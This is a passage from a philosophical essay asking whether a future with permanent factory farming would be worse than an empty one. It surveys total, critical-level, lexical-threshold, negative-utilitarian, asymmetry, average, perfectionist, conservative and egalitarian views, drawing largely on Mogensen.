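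Participants' answers changed in the expected direction, but much less than the scale implies. When the happy people are at +1 and the unhappy people at −100, weighting happiness and suffering equally requires 99% of people to be happy, but participants required only 82%. When the levels are +100 and −1, equal weighting requires only 1%, but participants required 62%. Participants seem to have wanted a comfortable majority to be happy, almost regardless of how happy or unhappy anyone was. The percentages are therefore poor evidence of how much happiness people think it takes to offset a given amount of suffering.

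The asymmetry also disappeared when Caviola and colleagues asked about adding one person to a world of a million neutral lives. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant no change, 157 participants gave average ratings of 5.06 for adding an extremely happy person and 3.08 for adding an extremely unhappy one. The distances of these averages from 4 did not differ significantly. This is some evidence that the procreation asymmetry, which implies that adding a happy life makes the world no better, is not common sense.

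People are much less willing to trade when they have to cause the suffering themselves. In a pilot study by Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman, 14 people imagined a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. All of them refused to press it. The least anyone would have accepted was 800 minutes of pleasure. When the benefit was a minute of pleasure for each of many people, all but one participant said no number of people would be enough. These answers may reflect a belief that hurting a stranger is wrong rather than a belief about which outcome is better.

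*Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* applies the surveyed asymmetry to the life evaluations in the World Happiness Report and finds that humanity's total turns negative. That calculation needs a stable ratio of happiness to suffering, which the answers about intensity do not provide. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* concludes more loosely that ordinary opinion favours giving priority to preventing futures with many miserable beings. The survey scenarios contained no animals. If people applied a three-to-one ratio to the imagined future, they would still judge it overwhelmingly good.

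### Would a designer of minds face the same asymmetry?

Evolution may explain why the worst pains seem stronger than the best pleasures, since a deadly injury reduces an animal's reproductive success far more than a single mating increases it. Carl Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, argued that someone designing minds from scratch would not face this asymmetry. He imagined computing hardware built to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, which he called hedonium, and its counterpart for pain, dolorium. He expected a joule to produce as much pleasure in hedonium as pain in dolorium, because pleasure and pain have similar requirements, such as conscious reflection and links to memory and decision-making.

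If he is right, classical utilitarians may have to reconsider whether a future with permanent, large-scale animal farming would be bad overall. A civilisation that spent a substantial share of a galaxy's energy on hedonium would create so much pleasure that the pleasure and suffering of all humans and animals on planets would be negligible in comparison. Such a future could be enormously good despite the farms, provided it did not also produce dolorium on a similar scale.

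Gwern, a commenter on Shulman's post, doubted the symmetry. He wrote that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, and that horrific pain is easy to cause by stimulating nerves, while pleasure is hard to induce. Shulman replied that these facts describe how evolution connected pain to damage, and that artificial minds need not be built the same way.

Simon Knutsson (2017), a philosopher sympathetic to giving suffering priority, objects that nobody has defined the units of pleasure and pain. He compares asking which is more energy-efficient with asking the same about fear and pride. One proposal defines a unit as a just noticeable difference in feeling, but a machine could maximise noticeable differences without seeming to suffer much. Knutsson adds that Shulman's claim leaves out the cost of building the hardware, which could be lower for pain. Even if a joule could produce equal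 total amounts of pleasure and pain, the most intense possible pain could still be far more intense than the most intense possible pleasure.

In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection”*, Magnus Vinding doubts that the peak of happiness matches the peak of suffering. If people mainly seek to satisfy needs and desires, there may be no pleasure beyond perfect contentment. Some Epicureans similarly thought that the complete absence of pain was the limit of pleasure.

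Shulman distinguishes the amount of pleasure or pain the hardware produces from the moral weight each deserves. A weak negative utilitarian can accept that H equals D and still require ten units of hedonium to offset each unit of dolorium. The argument also has little bearing on hens, whose capacity for pain and pleasure comes from evolution and breeding. It is mainly an objection to people who infer from their own worst and best experiences that pleasure can never be as intense as pain.

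### The Very Repugnant Conclusion

With any finite exchange rate, enough small goods can outweigh any amount of agony. A mild case is Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any ten billion people with excellent lives, some larger population would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Arrhenius described a harsher case, the Very Repugnant Conclusion. On the total view, for any population of excellent lives and any number of terrible lives, there is a better population made up of those terrible lives plus enough lives barely worth living.

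Suppose a hundred billion victims of torture, at −1 each, replace the hundred billion flourishing people, and we add people whose lives are worth +0.001 each. More than 200 trillion of these added lives would outweigh both the torture and the loss of everyone who flourished. An exchange rate of 3 raises the number only to 400 trillion. If the victims are farmed animals, a future with any number of them in agony could be better than a cruelty-free paradise, as long as it had enough mediocre lives.

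Some total utilitarians accept the Very Repugnant Conclusion and blame the discomfort on our inability to picture such large numbers. Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears argued in 2018 that all plausible theories imply this conclusion or something close to it, which would make it useless for choosing between theories. In *Minimalist extended very repugnant conclusions are the least repugnant*, Ajantaival (2022) disagrees. He defends minimalist views, on which nothing is independently good and outcomes are judged only by the bad things in them, such as suffering. On such a view, barely good lives cannot offset torture because they have no positive value. He grants that minimalist views also have repugnant implications, but argues that these are less repugnant.

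### Deducting a level from every life

The critical-level view blocks the conclusion as Arrhenius stated it. The view deducts a level c from each individual's lifetime welfare, so a life barely worth living counts against the outcome. Its defenders include John Broome, Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson. They like that a positive level avoids the Repugnant Conclusion and also favours long, unified lives. Mogensen explains that one life worth 10 is then better than two proportionally shorter lives worth 5 each, because the deduction applies once instead of twice.

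With c at 0.2, the people in the imagined future add 80 billion to the total and the animals subtract 0.12 billion. The total is negative only if c exceeds 0.998, which is almost the welfare level of a flourishing life.

The result is different for real farms because they produce so many short lives. In 2024 they killed about 11 land animals per person, or roughly 800 over a 75-year human life. On a scale where a human lifetime in full health scores 1, the average human lifetime scores 0.8, in line with the earlier illustration. Even if all 800 animals have exactly neutral lives, their deductions outweigh the human 0.8 once c passes 0.001, which is equivalent to about four weeks of good health. So if the same level applies to all species, almost any positive level makes a farming future worse than nothing, even without any suffering on the farms. At a level of 0.2, giving every chicken seven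 blissful weeks would barely change the total.

If the level of wellbeing a life must exceed to make the world better is the same for every species, the lives of most wild animals probably make the world worse, even if they are worth living. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson avoid this by setting a lower level for animals with less sense of their own past and future, and a level of zero for animals that live only in the present. Animal suffering and happiness then count much as they do on the total view. Mogensen objects that this brings back the Repugnant Conclusion, since enough ants with lives barely worth living would be better than any human population.

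### Mogensen's argument for a lexical threshold

On a lexical view, outcomes are ranked first by how much of the worst suffering they contain, with less being better. Happiness matters only between outcomes with equal amounts of that suffering, just as the second letters of words affect their order in a dictionary only when the first letters are the same.

Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives such a view from five premises, each of which he finds plausible to some extent:

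- Completeness, the condition already set out for gambles, applied here to populations.
- Transitivity, likewise applied to populations.
- Separability: adding the same unaffected individuals to two populations does not change which is better.
- No Reverse Repugnant Conclusion: some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are almost, but not quite, worth living.
- Outweighability: however many good lives we add to the world, we make it worse if we also add enough lives that are not worth living, even if those lives are only slightly bad.

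A lousy life here means one that is almost worth living. The proof begins by showing that a single tortured life is worse than any number of lousy ones. If this were false, one tortured life would be at least as good as some number k of lousy lives. By separability and transitivity, two tortured lives would then be at least as good as 2k lousy lives, three at least as good as 3k, and so on. This contradicts the fourth premise, that some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lousy ones.

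However many blissful lives we add, outweighability implies that adding enough lousy lives with them makes the whole addition bad. One tortured life is worse than all those lousy lives together, so replacing the lousy lives with one tortured life makes the addition even worse. No amount of bliss can therefore make up for one tortured life. Mogensen calls this result lexical threshold negative utilitarianism.

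If any animal in the imagined future has a life bad enough to pass the threshold, that one life makes the future worse than one with no value. Actual farm animals may not reach the threshold, because Mogensen applies it to the welfare of a whole life. A chicken that spends seven weeks in agony suffers much less in total than a person tortured for decades. Someone who sets the threshold at a certain intensity of pain, however brief, is more likely to conclude that farm animals reach it.

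Mogensen does not say that we should accept the conclusion, and he considers giving up each premise:

- He cannot take seriously the idea of giving up transitivity.
- Without separability, the value of having children could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, an implication that Parfit found absurd.
- Completeness is easier to give up, but a weaker conclusion survives: there is still some number of tortured lives that no happiness can offset. If that number is ten billion, it is tiny next to one estimate he cites of the people yet to live, which is 10²⁸.
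- Total utilitarians can reject the fourth premise, and accept that enough lousy lives are worse than ten billion lives of constant agony.

The remaining premise, outweighability, matters most for farms. We can reject it by describing each individual's welfare with two numbers, one for deep goods such as autonomy and meaning and one for trivial pleasures and pains. We add up each kind across the population and compare the trivial totals only when the deep totals are tied. The best human lives have positive deep value and lousy lives have none, so no number of lousy lives can outweigh the best human lives. If the lives of chickens raised for meat are lousy rather than terrible, even billions of those lives cannot outweigh the good in the best human lives.

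Mogensen thinks their lives could be like that. He relies on the agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk, who noted that the birds have ample food, water and litter to scratch in and judged that these farms do not cause large-scale suffering. Other experts disagree. *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson 2019) compares Norwood's ratings of American farm animals with those of Sara Shields, a specialist in animal welfare. On a scale from −10 to 10, Norwood gives chickens raised for meat a 3 and Shields gives them −8. They nearly agree about caged laying hens, which Norwood rates −8 and Shields −7. These ratings are two people's judgement calls, but if they are right, a caged hen's life is not even almost worth living.

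### Direct appeals to the worst suffering

Some defenders of lexical views appeal to cases instead of a proof. In Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", the happiness of a city depends on keeping one child in misery in a locked room. Some citizens leave when they learn of it, and many readers sympathise with them. The political theorist Jamie Mayerfeld uses a similar case from William James to support the view that no happiness can compensate for such suffering.

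Mogensen thinks readers are reacting to the wrong done to the child. He changes the story so that the child lives in a distant country and her misery doesn't benefit the city, though relieving it would still destroy the city's happiness. In this version, he no longer feels that the happiness must be given up to help her. Mayerfeld reports that he still feels this after a similar change. Farmed animals resemble the child in the original story, because people use them for their own benefit. Horror at a factory farm may therefore be a judgement that people are acting wrongly, which doesn't settle whether a future with such farms is worse overall than one with no value.

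In *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*, Vinding argues that imposing extreme suffering for the sake of extreme pleasure is far worse than imposing a very unpleasant experience for the sake of a very pleasant one. He says we avoid thinking about the worst suffering because it horrifies us, so we have to contemplate it before we can trust our priorities. This is fair, but we would need to contemplate extreme happiness too. Shulman suspects that our intuitions give more weight to suffering because we have never felt pleasures as extreme as the worst pains.

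### A chain of small steps

The main argument against lexical thresholds begins with one animal in agony at intensity 100 for a day. A million animals suffering for a day at intensity 99 is surely worse. A million times as many at intensity 98 is worse still. After 99 steps, the intensity is 1, a faint itch, and there are 10⁵⁹⁴ animals. If each step makes things worse and "worse than" is transitive, all those itches are worse than the day of agony. Nearly everyone thinks that enough happiness can offset any number of faint itches. If so, enough happiness can also offset the agony.

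A defender of thresholds can reject one of the steps, say the one from 63 to 62. Suffering at intensity 63 would then be worse than any amount of suffering at 62. Some place the line where pain becomes unbearable and the sufferer would give up anything to make it stop. This provides a reason for drawing the line there, but it still has to fall between two pains that are almost the same.

Others try to avoid drawing a sharp line. Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels do so by giving up transitivity. Parfit kept transitivity but suggested that populations whose lives differ in quality are often only imprecisely comparable, so that neither is better, yet they are not exactly equal. He was writing about good lives, but the same idea could block an argument that moves step by step through a series of pains, without there being a precise point where the argument fails. James Fanciullo argues that Parfit's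 proposal still has two objectionable implications, including an alternative version of the Repugnant Conclusion.

Michael Huemer has argued that risk raises a further problem for the view that no amount of happiness can offset extreme suffering. Almost any policy carries a tiny chance of causing such suffering. If even the smallest chance takes priority over any amount of happiness, happiness will hardly ever affect a decision. If small enough chances don't count, defenders of the view have to say how small, and many ignored chances can add up to a large one.

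I find neither side's costs easy to dismiss.

Keeping the threshold requires either a sharp line between degrees of suffering or some degrees that can't be compared, but without it, enough faint itches would be worse than torture.

### Negative utilitarianism and the world-exploder

Negative utilitarians hold that no amount of happiness can offset suffering. Karl Popper wrote that "pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure", though he later disowned the negative utilitarian reading of his work. The philosopher J. W. N. Watkins called himself a "sort of negative utilitarian", and Clark Wolf has defended a related principle for choices about population.

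If no amount of happiness can offset any suffering, a future with a hundred billion flourishing people and a single headache is worse than an empty one. The same is true of almost any future with sentient beings. Animal farming would make such a future worse, but freeing every animal would not be enough to make it as good as an empty one.

The best-known objection imagines a benevolent world-exploder who uses the painless weapon described earlier. Ingemar Hedenius raised it in Swedish in 1955 against his own view that goods cannot counterbalance certain evils. R. N. Smart (1958), in *Negative utilitarianism*, presented it in English and argued that adding Popper's principles of tolerance and resistance to tyranny would not fully solve the problem. His brother J. J. C. Smart (1989), in *Negative utilitarianism*, accepted giving priority to relieving misery only as a rule of thumb for public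 policy.

Knutsson replies that classical utilitarians face the same objection, because their theory also approves of killing everyone painlessly if the future holds more suffering than happiness. It even approves of this in a paradise without suffering, if the killer can replace the inhabitants with beings who are slightly happier in total. Negative utilitarianism forbids a replacement that increases suffering, however much happiness it brings. Classical utilitarians could answer that their theory recommends killing in fewer situations, but Knutsson points out that nobody has explained how to count the situations.

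His reply works against people who reject negative utilitarianism in favor of classical utilitarianism because of the killing. It does not work against people who think killing innocent people is wrong whatever the consequences, and it is not meant to defend the ranking of outcomes. In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) revises the theory by basing value on needs instead of pleasure and pain, so that it no longer requires an end to all sentient life.

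The ranking has problems that involve no killing. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comparing repugnant conclusions* answers an objection that compares a vast population of extremely happy people, who each have one slight complaint, to a much smaller population in hell. With enough complaints, adding up suffering makes hell the better outcome. A minimalist can avoid this result by giving the worst suffering lexical priority, so that no number of mild complaints can outweigh it, but then has to answer the argument from small steps.

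Richard Yetter Chappell objects to treating an empty world as ideal. He thinks a world full of people who love, discover and enjoy their lives is plainly better than a barren rock, and that a theory that ranks the rock higher because someone in the populated world has a bad day leaves out everything that makes life worthwhile. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) includes a reply to his paper "Rethinking the Asymmetry".

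If suffering makes the inhabited world worse because it is bad for those who feel it, happiness should make that world better because it is good for those who feel it. Minimalists can say that nobody on the rock is missing happiness, but nobody there enjoys the absence of suffering either. To block the inference, they have to show that happiness is only relief from need or discomfort. If they can't, the hundred billion flourishing lives count for something, and the remaining question is whether they count for enough to offset the suffering.

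## What do theories say that do not simply add up welfare?

Minimalists deny that any happiness has positive value. Many more people hold the narrower belief that it is good to make existing people happier, but not to create extra happy people. Under the procreation asymmetry, which builds on this belief, adding a life worth living makes the world neither better nor worse, but adding a life not worth living makes it worse.

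This seems to imply directly that a future with large-scale animal farming is worse than one with no value at all. The philosopher Nils Holtug imagines the last people on Earth deciding whether to have children. Among their billions of descendants, a few would be miserable. On this view, that misery counts against creating them, while the happiness of the rest does not count in favor, so it would be better if humanity ended. The conclusion would look even safer if the miserable were billions of caged hens instead of a few people.

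Mogensen thinks the argument fails even if we count everyone's misery correctly, because it combines the bad lives with the neutral ones in the wrong way.

### Neutral additions can cancel bad ones

Philosophers call the asymmetry's claim about happy lives the principle of neutrality. On one reading, a world with an extra good life is exactly as good as the world without it. John Broome showed why this can't be right. If a world contains one person at welfare 5, then on this reading adding a second person at 5 leaves it exactly as good, and so does adding that same person at 6. The two larger worlds must then be equally good, even though the second is better for one person and worse for no one.

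Defenders of neutrality therefore use a weaker reading, on which the larger world is neither better nor worse than the smaller one, nor exactly as good. This avoids Broome's first objection but has an odd result. If we start again with one person at 5 and add a second at 1, the world doesn't become worse. Moving both people to 4 then raises the total from 6 to 8 and removes the inequality, so it is an improvement. Two people at 4 are therefore no worse than one person at 5. Yet the original person has lost a unit of welfare, and the only other change was an addition that was supposed to be neutral. Broome calls such neutrality "greedy" because it can cancel out a bad thing.

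Holtug's argument assumes that a bad change plus a neutral change must add up to a bad change. Johann Frick calls this the decomposition principle, and anyone who accepts neutrality has good reason to reject it. Broome keeps the principle and gives up neutrality instead. He adds that greedy neutrality, which lets extra lives cancel other gains and losses, conflicts with the original intuition that we can usually ignore changes in population size when we decide what to do.

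In later work, Frick (2022) tries to avoid greediness by letting the ranking of two outcomes depend on which options are available. On this view, one person at welfare level 5 is better than two people at level 4 when those are the only options. Mogensen replies that outcomes can come about without anyone choosing them, in which case there is no set of options for the ranking to depend on. A farming future that nobody planned would be an example.

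### A farmed animal and two people

Mogensen gives a more direct argument, adapted from Tomi Francis, that involves three individuals. Suppose one is a farmed animal. The numbers represent each individual's lifetime welfare, with the animal's converted into human terms.

| Outcome | First person | Farmed animal | Second person | Total of the added lives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody added | 5 | – | – | – |
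| Two modest lives | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A farm | 5 | −1 | 5 | 4 |

By neutrality, adding two modest lives doesn't make the world worse. The farm outcome seems better than the outcome with two modest lives, because the second person gains 4 and the animal loses only 2. If adding nobody were better than the farm outcome, it would also be better than adding the two modest lives, which neutrality rules out. So the farm outcome is not worse than adding nobody, even though it contains a life not worth living.

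The argument needs a middle row that contains the same individuals as the farm, gives each of them a life worth living, and is still worse than the farm. If we compare outcomes with the same individuals by their totals, the middle row must have a lower total than the farm. Suppose the animal's welfare is −6 instead of −1. The added lives on the farm then total −1. Any row in which both added lives are worth living has a total above zero, so no middle row has a lower total than the farm, and the argument can't be made in this case.

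When the total is negative, we can argue in the opposite direction. If both added lives are at −0.25, they are equal and total −0.5, which is higher than the farm's −1. Among the same individuals, an equal distribution with a higher total is surely better, and Mogensen relies on a similar principle. So two lives at −0.25 are better than the farm. But the asymmetry implies that adding two lives slightly below zero is worse than adding nobody, so the farm must also be worse than adding nobody.

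A positive total doesn't make the farm better than nothing either. The farm's added lives total 4 in the original table. Adding two lives at 2.5 each instead would be better, but by neutrality even that would be no better than adding nobody. The asymmetry therefore implies that a farming future is worse than a valueless one if its lives have a negative total, and neither better nor worse if the total is positive. Rethink Priorities' median weights gave a total of −0.93 per person, so on this view a future with today's proportions would be worse than a valueless one. Neuron counts gave +0.78, which would make that future neither better nor worse.

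The favourable half of this result is easier to reject than the unfavourable half, which depends only on the principle about equal distributions. Someone who thinks that no gain to a person can justify pushing an animal's lifetime welfare below zero will deny that the farm is better than two modest lives.

David Benatar applies a similar asymmetry within a single life. He holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is not bad unless somebody is deprived of it. It follows that any life with some suffering is worse than never existing, and that it would be better if there were no more conscious life. On this view, a farming future is worse than nothing, but so is nearly every other future. Mogensen finds the same mistake here. Benatar agrees that a life with mild pleasure in each of two periods (1 and 1) and no pain is no worse than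 never existing. A life with great happiness followed by mild suffering (5 and −1) seems better than that one, so it can't be worse than never existing either. To avoid this conclusion, Benatar would have to deny that it is ever worth suffering a little for much greater happiness at another time.

### When value has a ceiling

If value grows in proportion to resources, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guarantee of what Moorhouse and MacAskill call common-sense utopia, a society confined to the solar system with a hundred billion free and wonderfully happy people at any time and little animal suffering. Many people find it fanatical to prefer the gamble and conclude that there must be a limit to how good a future can be. How such a limit affects the value of a future with animal farming depends on whether we apply it before or after subtracting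 the bad from the good.

Let g be the quantity of goods in a future and b the quantity of bads, in units that cancel one for one on a total view. Let v be a function that is zero at zero and rises towards a ceiling, more slowly the higher it gets. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish two ways of combining them:

- Separate aggregation: v(g) + v(−b)
- Joint aggregation: v(g − b)

They compare a future with 10 units of goods and 1 of bads to one with 5 units of goods and no bads. Suppose, for illustration, that x units of goods have value v(x) = x/(1 + x), which has a ceiling of 1, and that x units of bads have value −v(x). Separate aggregation values the goods and bads separately, so the mixed future gets v(10) − v(1) = 0.91 − 0.5 = 0.41, which is worse than the pure future's v(5) = 0.83. Joint aggregation subtracts the bads from the goods first, so the mixed future gets v(9) = 0.9 and is better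 than the pure one.

The gap becomes enormous at a cosmic scale. Suppose that a common-sense utopia around one star is halfway to the ceiling on value, and that a civilisation fills all 10²² stars within reach. If it uses one part in 10²² of its resources for bad things, the bads amount to one star system's worth. With the same curve for goods and bads, they score −0.5. The goods can score at most 1, so this tiny share of resources removes half of the achievable value.

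The table uses the same function, with one star system as the unit. In the "ceiling only" column, the value of goods has a ceiling, but the badness of bads grows without limit.

| Bads, in star systems | Separate, ceiling and floor | Separate, ceiling only | Joint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | just below 0 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.10 | −8 | 1.00 |
| 1 million | 0.000001 | −999,999 | 1.00 |

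If the floor mirrors the ceiling, the total value can come close to zero but stays above it as long as goods exceed bads. A vast and mostly happy civilisation with a million star systems of farms would then be worth almost nothing, but still more than an empty universe. Without a floor, or with one well below −1, the total turns negative once the bads exceed roughly one star system's worth, which is as much suffering as common-sense utopia has happiness. By Rethink Priorities' median estimates, today's farms cause about 14 billion units of suffering, where one unit is equal in size to the welfare of a person in full health. About seven planets farmed on today's scale would therefore outweigh the happiness of 10²² star systems.

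Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that bads have any meaningful floor. If they did, a vast number of extra miserable lives would make a world already close to the floor barely worse, so the view could imply that we should create those lives for the sake of a small amount of happiness. They also think it more natural to apply the function to goods and bads separately than jointly. Of the views with a ceiling, they regard separate aggregation without a floor as perhaps the least implausible. It is also the view on which the fewest farms are enough to make a future worse than one with no value.

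Joint aggregation never changes the sign of the total, because v(g − b) is negative only when the bads, b, exceed the goods, g. A farming future is therefore worse than nothing in exactly the same cases as on the total view. However, joint aggregation gives small differences too much weight when goods and bads nearly cancel. Suppose a future contains a million galaxies of misery and exactly enough happiness to cancel it. Adding a utopia around one star would raise the future's value from zero to halfway up the scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this "scale-tipping" and find it strange. The same objection applies to adding one star system of farms.

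The views above cap the difference our civilisation makes, but one could instead cap the value of the whole universe. If the universe contains a great many other civilisations, ours would move the total only slightly along the curve, and any smooth curve is almost straight over such a short stretch. With joint aggregation, a farming future would then be valued much as it is on the total view. With separate aggregation, the number of bads elsewhere affects how heavily ours count. With the function used here and twice as much good as bad elsewhere, each new unit of bad would count about four times as much as a unit of good. Capping only the difference we make avoids this dependence on other civilisations, but it can favour one option even when another gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value.

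### Averages, and everyone who has already lived

Average utilitarianism values an outcome by the average lifetime welfare of everyone in it. Variable-value views multiply that average by a factor that grows with the population but levels off, so adding people matters less and less as the population grows, until it hardly matters at all. On both kinds of view, whether a new life makes things better depends on the welfare of others, including individuals who died long ago.

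In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) use "background population" to mean everyone who exists regardless of what we choose. They prove that as this population grows, average and variable-value views come to rank outcomes as a critical-level view does, with the critical level set at the background population's average welfare.

Suppose one possible future contains 10 people at welfare 10 and another contains 1,000 beings at welfare 1. If we count only these lives, the averages are 10 and 1, so the small future is better on the average view. If we also count a million past lives at welfare zero, the averages become about 0.0001 and 0.001, and the large future is better, as it is on the total view. The ranking switches once there are more than 100 such past lives.

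On the average view, a farming future is worse than a valueless future if the average life in it is worse than the average life already lived. It could therefore be worse even if its total welfare is positive, or better even if its total welfare is negative.

Most past lives belonged to wild animals. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, and 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates in the last 500 million years. They assume an average lifespan of ten years, which is probably far too long and would make these counts too low. Only about 10¹¹ humans have ever lived. Because most animals live briefly, they expect average welfare across all these lives to be very close to zero, and probably slightly negative if welfare consists of pleasure and pain. They describe all of this as enormously speculative.

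The average life in a farming future would also have a value close to zero. Today's farms kill about 80 animals a year for each living person, most of them shrimps, or about 6,000 over a 75-year human life. Spreading the earlier total of −0.93 over all those individuals gives an average of about −0.00015, where 1 is a human lifetime in full health. This equals the loss of about four good days. A future of permanent factory farming would therefore raise the average if the average past life was worth −0.001, making it better than a future with no value, but would lower the average and be worse if the average past life was exactly neutral. Nobody can measure the welfare of extinct mammals precisely enough to distinguish these cases.

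A more troubling problem is that the average view can favor creating a farmed animal whose life is not worth living. Using the same median weight, a chicken that spends seven weeks halfway between neutral welfare and the worst it can experience has a lifetime welfare of about −0.0003. With a past average of −0.001, hatching that chicken raises the average and so, on this view, makes the world better. Parfit made the general point with a case called Hell Three, in which most people live in torment and could have children who would suffer slightly less. The average view implies that having these children would be an improvement, and Mogensen reports that most specialists find this extremely implausible.

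Other people's intuitions are less settled. In the survey by Caviola and colleagues, participants who compared concrete populations tended to prefer adding miserable people if this raised average welfare. When asked the question in the abstract, participants on average rated the addition only mildly undesirable, at 3.31 on a scale where 4 meant neither good nor bad.

Life on other planets could change these conclusions. Tarsney and Thomas write that if advanced alien civilisations outnumber wild animals, the background average welfare might be very high, very low or anything in between. If it were 0.5, any future whose inhabitants averaged less than that would be worse than nothing, with or without farms.

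Variable-value views give the same verdicts only if the background population is large enough, and there is no general threshold for how large it must be. A million years of farming at today's rate would kill about 6.5 × 10¹⁷ animals. That is roughly the lower estimate of the number of past mammals, but only about a thousandth of the number of past vertebrates. If a civilisation farmed on thousands of planets, its animals could outnumber all past vertebrates, and the past population would then be too small to guarantee the same verdicts.

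An averagist could exclude the past by adopting a rule Nick Bostrom has suggested, on which agents consider only the part of the universe they can still affect. A valueless future would then contain nobody to average over, so average utilitarianism would leave its value undefined. If we stipulate that its value is zero, a farming future is worse than the valueless one exactly when its total welfare is negative, as on the total view.

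The rule also creates conflict between people who share the same values and information. In one of Tarsney and Thomas's examples, an earlier agent has to create either a short early life at welfare 0 or a later one at −1. A later agent will then create either three people at 5 or one person at 6. If the earlier agent chose the life at 0, it has ended by then, so the later agent ignores it and picks the one person at 6. If the life at −1 is still to come, the later agent picks the three people, because they do more to dilute the misery. The earlier agent prefers that result and so creates the life at −1. Both agents would have preferred the life at 0 followed by the three people to this outcome.

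The background population is still large if small animals count as fractions of an individual. Weighting mammals by lifespan and by number of neurons in the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, leaves the equivalent of about 2.3 × 10¹³ past individuals, thousands of times the present human population.

### Excellence

Perfectionists value achievement in art, science, politics or sport for its own sake, whether or not it makes anyone's life go better. In Thomas Hurka's version, the good consists in developing the capacities central to human nature. A future with animal farming could contain a great deal of such excellence. The suffering of hens would not reduce it, because excellence seems to have no negative counterpart: a person can fail to develop a talent, but can't develop it to a degree below zero.

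If we add up excellence, therefore, perfectionism can't rank any future below an empty one. Someone who values both excellence and welfare can still rank a future below an empty one if its suffering outweighs everything else. How much suffering a civilisation's achievements could offset again depends on how much weight each gets.

Hurka finds it more plausible to average excellence than to add it up, at least in large populations. Mogensen illustrates the idea with Francis Ford Coppola, whose career might have been a greater achievement if he had stopped making films soon after *Apocalypse Now*, because his later films, though real achievements, are not as good. A long, comfortable future could similarly lower the average excellence of human history. Hurka also holds that the first proof of a theorem or the first ascent of a mountain has the most value, and that each repetition adds less.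 Unless the supply of possible achievements is huge, a civilisation that lasts for millions of years will run short of new ones.

On this version, a farming future could be worse than nothing, but not because of the animals. A vegan civilisation with equally dull art would score just as badly. Parfit seems to have judged a history by its highest peak when he wrote about the achievements still to come. By that standard, the farming future would not be worse than nothing, because a later decline can't lower the peak.

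One could extend perfectionism to animals by asking whether each creature realises the nature of its own kind. A sow who can't build a nest does not, but her failure adds neither good nor bad. Breeders could also remove the failure by changing the animal's nature. Mogensen raises this problem with the Eloi, the small and feeble-minded descendants of humanity in H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*. They fall short of human nature, but if evolution has given them a different nature, they realise it fully. He finds it hard to believe that nothing regrettable has happened. The same problem would arise for a line of sows bred to want nothing beyond a stall.

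### Keeping what is valuable

G. A. Cohen defended a conservative attitude to valuable things, in a sense largely unrelated to party politics. He argued that we have reason to keep such things even when we could replace them with something better, because we value the things themselves and not just the amount of value in the world. Frick applies this to humanity, arguing that our intellectual, emotional and moral capacities make the species worth preserving, and that this explains why people want humanity to continue without wanting it to be as numerous as possible.

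Mogensen doubts that this could keep a farming future above zero when its suffering outweighs its happiness. Cohen meant the attitude for things that are valuable on the whole, and he excluded unjust social arrangements even if they have some value. If human survival brings more suffering than happiness, that is strong evidence that humanity is not valuable on the whole in Cohen's sense. Robert Nozick drew a similar conclusion from the Holocaust, writing that the end of humankind would no longer be a special tragedy because the species that did this had lost its claim to be worth preserving.

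A conservative might answer that we should condemn the farms and keep the species. That is a sensible reply today, since people could abolish animal farming and survive. But in a permanent farming future they never abolish it, so keeping the species means keeping the farms too. It may still be unfair to judge a whole species by its worst institution, particularly if a small group made that institution permanent and most people had no say.

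Conservatism also fits badly with the procreation asymmetry, although Frick hoped to combine them, because greedy neutrality can cancel good things as well as bad ones. Suppose one person has a welfare of 5, and we could raise it to 6 while adding a second person at 1. The result would be worse than having both people at 5, which by neutrality is no better than having the first person alone at 5. So benefiting the first person while making a neutral addition isn't an improvement. The value of preserving humanity could be cancelled in the same way once survival brings many new lives.

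Conservatism gives no reason of its own to rank a farming future below a future with no value. At most, it gives a farming future no extra credit for the survival of something valuable, and the ranking then depends on how one's other moral views weigh the suffering. Conservatives who also value other species have a further complaint against humanity, because over the last 500 years mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians have died out at least as fast as species did in the five great mass extinctions. But this is little reason to prefer a future with no value, since it would have no animals at all.

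### Equality and rights

If inequality is bad in itself, an empty universe is better in one respect, because it contains none. A farming future contains a great deal, provided that inequality between people and hens counts. Many philosophers find it hard to believe that it does. Shelly Kagan argues that egalitarians have to accept this if they give all animals equal moral status. The gap between people and hens would then be among the worst inequalities, because people have access to goods that hens could never have.

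The result depends on whether we count equality as well as inequality. If we only add up the differences between all pairs of individuals, a larger unequal population is always worse. Gustaf Arrhenius suggests that pairs of equals should also count in a population's favour. On farms, this would have the grotesque consequence of counting equal misery as a benefit. If today's 23.7 billion chickens were all equally badly off, they would form about 2.8 × 10²⁰ equal pairs, more than the 1.9 × 10²⁰ unequal pairs they form with people. Either way, egalitarians usually let welfare outweigh equality, so inequality alone would seldom make a good future worse than one with no value.

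On rights-based views, even farms where the animals are content can be wrong, because using a sentient being merely as a means to someone else's ends wrongs it. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that owning a digital mind with moral status may likewise be wrong in itself, even if it enjoys its life and wants to do its work.

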